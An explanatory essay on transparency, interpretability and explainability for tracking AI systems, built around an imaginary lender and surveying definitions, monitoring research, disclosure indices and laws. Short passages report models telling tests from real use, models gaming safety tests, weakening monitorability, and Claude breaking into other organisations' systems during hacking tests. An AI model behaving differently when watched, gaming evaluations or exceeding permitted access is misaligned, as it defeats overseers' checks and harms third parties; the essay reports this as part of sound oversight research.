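# Transparency, interpretability and explainability as tools for tracking AI systems and their effects on society

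## What is there to track in a deployed AI system, and why is it hard to see?

Transparency, interpretability and explainability are three approaches to finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and why. Transparency is about how much information on a system people can obtain, interpretability is about how well a person can understand a model's computations, and explainability is about whether anyone can account for an output in terms its audience understands. The people who want this knowledge range from engineers who have to fix faults to applicants who want to contest refusals. AI systems already assess borrowers, rank job applicants and flag insurance claims, according to an article from United Nations University.

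### Models, weights and activations

An imaginary lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse loans. The main part of the system is a model, which turns an input into an output. The input is a list of numbers about the applicant, such as income and debts, and the output is an estimate of the risk that the applicant will fail to repay. Some lenders calculate that risk with a short formula that anyone can read, but this one uses a neural network, the kind of model that most advanced AI now relies on.

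A neural network consists of many small calculating units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called weights, then adds up the results and passes the total on. The number it passes on is its activation. Suppose a neuron receives a loan applicant's income and debt in tens of thousands of pounds, with weights of 0.8 and −1.2. For an applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £20,000, the total is 0.8 × 4 − 1.2 × 2 = 0.8. With a debt of £30,000 instead, the total is −0.4, which many networks change to zero before passing it on. The activations change with each application, while the weights stay the same.

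Nobody at the lender chose the value −1.2. It came from training, in which a program runs the network on past borrowers, compares each estimate with what the borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the estimates become useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the same process leads early layers of image networks to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combine these into faces or objects. Training finds these features without a programmer specifying them.

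With one neuron and two labelled inputs, a reader can see that debt counts against the applicant. A large network can't be read this way. Neurons in later layers receive the activations of earlier neurons, not income and debt, and a single fact about the applicant can affect the result along thousands of routes, some of which cancel out. The largest models have many billions of weights, and the file that holds them has no labels to show what any neuron stands for. The program code doesn't help either, since it consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same code with different weights would approve different people. Anyone who can run the network can find out what it does with a particular application, but there is no general way to tell from the weights how it will treat applications that nobody has tried. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the inner workings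 of general-purpose models "poorly understood".

How much of this a person can examine depends on their access. Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and activations. A tester with black-box access to the lender's model could submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the results. With white-box access, the tester could also record which activations changed, though it is harder to work out what those changes mean.

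### The model and the system around it

The network outputs only a number. The deployed system is the model together with the software, settings, users and procedures through which it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

The lender's system includes a program that fetches applicants' records, a cut-off that turns the estimated risk into a yes or no, and a loan officer who can overrule the result. Somebody who studied the model alone would miss the effects of the cut-off and of errors in the records. An applicant with an estimated risk of 22 per cent is approved if the cut-off is 25 per cent and refused if it is 20 per cent, even though the model's weights are the same. If the program fetches a salary figure from three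 years ago, the applicant can still get the wrong answer from a model that calculates correctly.

Often no single party can see the whole system. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to collect the difficulties that practitioners face, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They report that developers may not know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them, and that customers complain that they cannot see what outside suppliers do with their data. If the imaginary lender had bought its model, it would have the records of its decisions, but the weights would be with the supplier.

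### One output, behaviour over time, and effects

An applicant who has just been refused a loan cares about one output of the system. They want to know which facts in the application led to it and whether a smaller loan would have been approved. Even complete answers would reveal little about how the system treats everyone else.

The lender's managers and its regulator are more likely to ask how the system behaves over time, across thousands of decisions. That behaviour can change while every weight stays fixed. If a large local employer closes, this autumn's applicants will differ from the borrowers in the training data, and risk estimates that were accurate in spring may now be too low. Engineers call this drift. Rao and colleagues list it among the things practitioners struggle to detect. Missing baselines make detection harder, because without a record of how the system performed at the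 start, nobody can tell how far it has moved. Suppliers also release new versions and features quickly, so a system may change without any decision by the organisation that uses it.

Effects on people and institutions mostly happen outside the system. An applicant who is refused a loan may borrow from a more expensive lender, or give up on opening a shop. Loan officers who have seen a long run of sensible recommendations may stop checking them, which is known as automation bias. Neither effect appears in the model's weights, and the lender's log of decisions may not record them either. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. But they cover only the system and the components it directly interacts with, and leave out broader social and economic trends. To study those trends, researchers also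 need evidence about people's lives.

### Audit, monitoring and investigation

An audit examines a system before release or at intervals. Monitoring tracks it while it is in use, and an investigation reconstructs an incident after it happens. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the same division.

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial computer vision products from companies including IBM and Microsoft performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems in response. In 2019, NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and again found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, point out that both studies tested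 systems at a single point in time, and suggest that governments run such tests continuously.

Another weakness of a snapshot is that test conditions differ from real use. Rao and colleagues note that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for advanced general-purpose models to distinguish a test from real use, so an audit could miss a dangerous capability. This is much less of a concern for the lender's network, which receives a row of numbers and returns a single number.

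Monitoring avoids part of the problem because it draws on real cases. The lender might compare each week's approvals and risk estimates with those of the first month, and call in a person when the difference passes a limit. This takes money and staff time, and can intrude on the privacy of the people in the records. Human reviewers may not keep up with a system that acts quickly and on a large scale.

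Investigating an AI system's decision depends on records saved beforehand. To reconstruct a disputed loan refusal, a lender needs the applicant's data as they stood that day, the version of the model's weights, the cut-off for approval, and a note of what the loan officer did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a property of the system and its organisation, which depends on how available, accessible and traceable the system's data, decisions and processes are. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that logs are hard to assemble when a system runs across many machines. Some logs also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

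All of this may become harder with advanced AI. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts), its actions in the world, and the messages AI systems send one another. The institute judges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But Taylor and colleagues' study, based on 25 expert interviews and the literature, supports the view that the foundations of this oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) could draw on tests of new models before their release. It reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

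### What makes an observation a measurement

Suppose a manager at the lender notices that many young applicants are refused. "Unfairness to the young" is too vague to measure, so the manager has to choose a specific quantity. It could be the gap in approval rates between applicants under 30 and over 30 in a given month, or the same gap among applicants with equal incomes. If the overall gap is 15 percentage points and the gap at equal incomes is 3, both figures can be correct, and the lender may well prefer to publish the smaller one.

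Social scientists study some concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness. They connect such a concept to data with a measurement model, a statistical model of how the two relate. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) argues that AI developers' safety policies need the same discipline.

An instrument is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. The share of approved borrowers who repay is easy to calculate, but as a measure of a lender's decisions it leaves out everyone the system refused. A system that turned away thousands of sound borrowers could still have an excellent repayment record. Nobody can check the refusals directly, because the people refused had no chance to repay a loan. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed shows that records of the right answer for deployed systems often arrive late, are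 expensive or do not exist.

Reliability means that an instrument gives the same reading when someone repeats the measurement. A simple scoring network normally returns the same estimate each time it receives the same application, but a language model may answer identical requests differently, so repeated measurements of it can disagree. If the lender used a language model to read payslips, a single run on an application would prove little, whereas 100 runs with 8 refusals would give an estimate of the refusal rate and some idea of its uncertainty. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that people who monitor AI ignore such uncertainty.

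Error rates are another thing to track. Suppose the lender installs a detector for decisions that rest on out-of-date records. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the faulty decisions (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones (its false positive rate). If 100 out of 10,000 decisions are faulty, the detector flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 sound decisions, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged decisions are faulty. If only 10 in 10,000 decisions were faulty, that figure would fall below 2 per cent with the same detector.

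To learn those rates, somebody has to check a sample of cases by other means. This groundwork is often missing for the newest AI systems. Many monitoring techniques are new, and their limits are poorly understood, according to UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on the developers' own tests may show only that training taught the models to game those tests.

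### Where the measurement approach comes from

Much of this thinking reached AI policy through a workshop at Stanford University on 30 October 2019, attended by more than 150 experts from fields including economics, law and computer science. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) drew six central problems from the workshop's more than 40 presentations. Two of these were how to measure the risks of deployed systems and how to measure AI's effects on society.

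The economist Susan Athey opened the day with a problem the lender also faces. Researchers often care about an outcome that is years away, so they need an early measure that predicts it. The lender might use missed payments in the first three months to predict failure to repay over ten years. Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure can make the long-term outcome worse. A lender that rewarded its managers for fewer early missed payments could end up with loans that start with tiny instalments and default later.

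Whittlestone and Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems and their impacts. They argued that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI mainly by convening experts when the need arises. Under the proposal, governments would have only the access to commercial products that an ordinary customer has, which protects trade secrets but in most cases limits governments to black-box access. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without this capacity, private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them. Five years later, Rao and colleagues still found a lack of trusted standards and confusion about what to monitor. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez wrote in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools for evaluating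 the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed.

Some critics doubt that better instruments are the answer. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) objects that oversight relies on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and proposes governing through inquiry instead. The objection is strongest when an auditor infers from test results how a system behaves in use. It applies less to a count of real refusals in the lender's records, although someone still has to find out why the refusals happened and whether they were right.

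## How do transparency, interpretability and explainability differ?

Researchers and official bodies use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in conflicting ways. Suppose the imaginary lender asks two suppliers for an "interpretable" credit model. One delivers a short formula that any employee can work through by hand. The other delivers a neural network and a program that attaches a sentence of reasons to each refusal. Both suppliers could cite published definitions that support calling their product interpretable. Anyone who wants to measure transparency, interpretability or explainability therefore has to decide which property the word refers to.

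### Early attempts at a definition

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She dates the field to at least the early 1990s, but definitions came much later. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

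The papers did agree that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

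Lipton divides the proposed ways of making models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and weights to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it always reaches the same solution.

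A model can do well on one level and badly on another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Nobody can do this in their head for 5,000 inputs, and a small neural network may be easier to simulate than a linear model of that size, even though many people regard linear models as interpretable by nature. The weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or weak immunity.

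Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, include the audience in their definition of interpretability: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They don't think every system needs it. Software that sorts post by postal code doesn't, because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in use. Systems need interpretability when nobody can write down everything they should do. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to turn "fair" into a complete set of rules for the training program.

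They also proposed three ways to test whether an explanation is good. The most direct is to give it to the people who will use it, in their real work. The lender could count how many faulty refusals its loan officers catch with and without explanations. A second test, which is easier to run, gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. The easiest test involves no people and measures a stand-in for the quality of the explanation, such as the number of rules in a model. That number is informative only if earlier experiments with people have shown that fewer rules help.

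### NIST's three questions

Official American usage follows NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security, including the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, with harmful bias kept under control. Validity and reliability are the basis for the rest, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when a more interpretable model predicts less accurately.

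In this scheme, transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. If the lender refuses an applicant because the estimated risk is 22 per cent and the cut-off is 20, a record of those figures and the refusal would come under transparency. An account of how the network turned the application into 22 per cent would come under explainability. A statement that the loan is too large for someone with this applicant's debts would come under interpretability.

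NIST researchers defined explanation more broadly two years earlier. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) counted any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process as an explanation, which would include the statement about the applicant's debts. The 2023 chapter borrows wording from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, to define reliability, accuracy and robustness, but cites no standard for its definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability.

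In the framework's Measure function, NIST tells organisations to choose metrics for their most significant risks first, and to document any risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. It suggests checking whether the people concerned have access to the information they need about a system's design, development, deployment, use and evaluation. The lender could list 20 items of this information and count how many a refused applicant can obtain. This would be a crude measure of transparency, since a useless document would count as much as a revealing one. NIST also asks for people other than the system's front-line developers to take part in the assessments.

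In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI in general. The new version may change the 2023 definitions.

### The same questions under different names

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it partly by the causal-mechanistic explanations it produces, which describe how a network's internal steps cause its outputs. NIST's term for such work would be explainability, because it answers "how". *Considerations for a More Ethical Approach to Data in AI* reverses NIST's terms, using interpretability for "how" and explainability for "why".

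Others, including *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) associates interpretability with the model and explainability with the people who receive the explanation, but adds that there is no consensus on how the two differ in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature very hard to follow "even for us".

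"Transparency" is also ambiguous. Lipton uses it to mean understanding a model's mechanism, whereas Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to mean information about how people designed, tested and govern a system. Mittelstadt also distinguishes traceability, which concerns the records an investigator needs.

Definitions also differ on whether one property requires another. NIST presents the three as distinct characteristics that support each other. In *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues ask much the same what, how and why questions, but they make each property depend on the ones before it. In their account, an algorithm must be transparent before it can be explainable. To be interpretable, it must be both, and people must also know what its variables mean in the outside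 world and how they relate.

From here on, transparency means the extent to which information about a system, such as its data, design, tests, uses and incidents, is available to a given audience. Interpretability means the extent to which a person can understand how a model computes its outputs. Explainability means the extent to which someone can account for a system's output or behaviour in a way that the intended audience understands, whether or not anyone can read the model. Sorted by question, the competing terms line up like this:

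| Source | How does the model work? | Why this output? | What information is available about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | explainability | interpretability | transparency |
| Tomova and colleagues | explainability | interpretability | transparency |
| *Considerations for a More Ethical Approach to Data in AI* | interpretability | explainability | – |
| Lipton | transparency | post-hoc explanation | – |
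| Mittelstadt | interpretability | interpretability | transparency |
| Usage from here on | interpretability | explainability | transparency |

A contract or law that requires an "explainable" model could therefore mean anything from a map of a network's internal steps to a sentence about debts. Buyers can protect themselves by specifying in the contract what question an explanation must answer, instead of just using the word "explainable".

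### Four test cases

Anyone can download a language model with published weights and inspect every number in it. But *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) points out that scientists may know all the parameters of a deep network and still not understand it. The model is transparent in one respect but hardly interpretable. It may not even be very transparent overall, because a developer can publish the weights without disclosing the training data, the safety tests or any incidents.

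Suppose the lender replaces its network with a scorecard of ten rules. An income above £30,000 adds 20 points, each recent missed payment subtracts 15, and applicants need 50 points to pass. A loan officer can work out any score in a minute, so the model is highly interpretable, but applicants never see the rules. The lender might defend the secrecy by arguing that people would game the system. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their ratio of debt to available credit, one factor in their credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay. A definition of transparency has to name an audience, because this scorecard is transparent to the lender's staff but not to applicants.

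A lender's opaque network might make the decision while a separate program picks a reason code, a short standard phrase such as "debts too high for income". Applicants understand the phrase, so the system is explainable to them, even though nobody can follow how the network reached the decision. Tomova and colleagues would not call the system explainable, because their definition requires a technical account of how the algorithm computes its output.

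The phrase may also be false. Perhaps the network reacted mainly to the applicant's postcode, and the program chose "debts" because that reason fits most refusals. Phillips and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a system gives an explanation, whether the explanation is accurate, and whether the decision is accurate. The lender could be right to refuse and still give the wrong reason. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output. Lipton gives an example where faithfulness is doubtful. Researchers trained one model to choose actions and another to explain the first model's strategy in words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to sound like the players, so its explanations may not have described how the first model made its decisions.

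The lender's engineer receives a chart of how much each input raised or lowered the estimated risk, and immediately sees that the debt ratio decided the case. The applicant gets the same chart but doesn't understand it. Phillips and colleagues call an explanation meaningful only if its intended recipient understands it, so by their standard the system is explainable to the engineer but not to the applicant. They also note that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system.

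Simplifying the chart would help, but some detail would be lost. Phillips and colleagues compare this to the way a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a friend. A plainer explanation may still leave out what its reader most needs. Kaur and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to its diagnosis, but not that the model had little training data on patients like the one being diagnosed.

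### Krishnan's case against interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the discussion of interpretability starts from the wrong place, partly because the term's meaning is unclear. Defining an interpretable algorithm as one that people can understand leaves open what "understand" means. A person might want to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the grounds that would justify it, and these can be very different. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, replies "with an account of how their neurons are firing". Such a reply may correctly describe what caused the answer without justifying it.

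Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. People who treat it as the problem to be solved may overlook other ways to reach the goal. If the lender wants to know whether its network penalises young applicants, it can run a black-box test that changes only the applicant's age, without examining the network's weights. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose a compatible alternative in which an organisation publishes an algorithm's goal, how far the algorithm achieves it, and the evidence for this. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also put justifiability ahead of explainability.

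Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that other solutions exist but see no reason to stop defining the term. They argue that neural networks are already explainable in the sense used by philosophers of science. A physicist can explain an event by deducing it from laws and facts. Replacing one law with 50 smaller ones that together imply it makes the deduction harder to follow but keeps it valid. Likewise, a full list of the multiplications and additions in the lender's network would explain the 22 per cent, though it would be too long for anyone to grasp. Interpretation, as they define it, turns such an explanation into a more understandable one.

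Beisbart and Räz find this distinction arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if the networks already were, and they are trying to understand the model, not an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding.

Beisbart and Räz also call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", because interpretability may be worth having for its own sake, and even if it is only a means, it could be an all-purpose one, like money. They also think justification requires some interpretability. A refused loan applicant mostly wants the reasons that justify the decision, but the lender can't say which reasons the decision rested on without at least a partial explanation of how it was made.

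Krishnan's argument is strongest where people know what they are looking for. The age test is direct and easy to run, but someone has to think of age first. In the pneumonia case, a hospital would have had to suspect a problem with asthma before testing the model for it, whereas a doctor who could read the model might have found the strange rule by accident. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this situation in mind when they tied interpretability to goals that nobody can fully specify. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

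### Definitions that guide design

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that existing definitions of interpretability are not "actionable". For example, one common definition calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This gives engineers a rough idea of the goal but no principles for building a model that meets it.

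Their own definition compares two routes to an answer. Call the model *m*, the user's reasoning *h*, and the translation from the model's terms into the user's *τ*. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

Suppose the lender's model receives the numbers 4 and 3, representing an income of £40,000 and debts of £30,000, and returns a 1. On the left-hand route, the loan officer translates the 1 as "refuse". On the right-hand route, the officer translates the inputs as "moderate income, heavy debts" and decides without the model. If the officer also decides to refuse, the routes agree for this application. If they agree for only some applications, the model is partly interpretable. The routes might agree more or less often for a different officer using the same model.

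Nobody can check every input directly, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues show that the check becomes manageable if a small set of concepts carries all the information relevant to the output, and if the translation preserves what each concept applies to. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have only 1,024 combinations. Engineers could build the lender's network to first work out whether an applicant has heavy debts, a steady income and a clean payment record, and then decide from those answers alone.

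However, the equation compares only results, not the steps that produce them. An officer who had learned from long experience to predict every refusal would satisfy it without knowing how the network computes anything. The labels could also be wrong. If the part of the network labelled "steady income" had learned to detect applicants over 40, the officer's list of concepts would show income where the network was using age.

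## What can outsiders learn from disclosure, legal rights and auditor access?

Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI system, so most of what they know about it comes from the organisation that built or uses it. That organisation may publish information voluntarily, hand it over because a law requires it, or show it in confidence to an evaluator who then reports in public. The conclusions outsiders can draw depend on how much of this information they receive and whether anyone independent has checked it.

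### What developers and governments publish

The model card is the standard document for a single model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card states what a model is for, what data its developers trained and tested it on, and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people. If the supplier of the lender's network published one, a journalist might learn that the network predicts repayment well overall but poorly for applicants under 25.

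Developers often leave out the parts of a model's documentation that would be most useful for tracking AI systems and their effects. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Companies that build the most capable language models publish system cards, which cover safety tests and the safeguards around a model. These sometimes contain unwelcome results. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, cites the system cards of four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which had speculated during safety tests that they were being tested. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this themselves,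 but they still see only the tests that a company chose to run and report.

Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. In Britain, departments describe a tool's purpose, its data and the role of human staff on a standard form, which the government made compulsory for central departments in 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a use of AI since the change. A register entry reveals little about how well a system works, but it lets people know the system exists so that they can question it.

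In July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during four tests of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, staff noticed the missing set, which contained a fourth incident.

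Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are far too few to estimate how many incidents it would miss.

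The same is true of a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. The company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of academic researchers has scored AI companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), assessed 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100. Each indicator has a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. To satisfy one of them, a company must disclose the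 five main sources of a given type of training data.

The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices and add disclosures.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
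|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, so readers can't tell whether a model did well because it is capable or because it had memorized test material.

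Part of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time, all below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The proportion of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

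Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Changes of a few points in the criteria would not easily explain drops that large.

DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on the index, although anyone can download their models' weights, which suggests that publishing weights is only one part of transparency. The index measures whether companies disclose information, so a high score doesn't show that their models are safe or that the disclosures are true. The scores also date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind them, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which all have newer successors.

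### State laws in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some disclosures that were previously voluntary. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part.

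California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot demand to see these reports, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without the companies' names. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

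The definition of an incident is narrow, covering mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so companies may not have to report events like these. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, provided they describe the kind of information they removed and why.

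New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it goes further by requiring large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. An applicant would learn nothing about the imaginary lender from any of these laws, because its small network is far below their thresholds.

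### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates many systems by their use, whatever their size. It classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with uses such as recruitment and the grading of students. Suppliers of these systems must give the organisations that use them (deployers) instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must include its performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how staff can oversee the system and interpret its output.

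After the sale, the supplier must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Practitioners told NIST's researchers that developers may not know how customers use their models, a problem these duties address. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the supplier about serious incidents.

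People also gain a right to an explanation. If a lender relies on a high-risk system to refuse a loan, the applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so a refused applicant still has to rely on older law.

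Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training. Training content is one of the topics on which companies score lowest in the transparency index.

### A refused applicant's right to reasons

Europe's older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual's case.

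The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked for an explanation of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more.

The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the imaginary lender could tell an applicant that the system would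 have approved the loan if their debts had been £20,000 instead of £30,000.

The court ruled that a company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can therefore examine material that the customer never sees.

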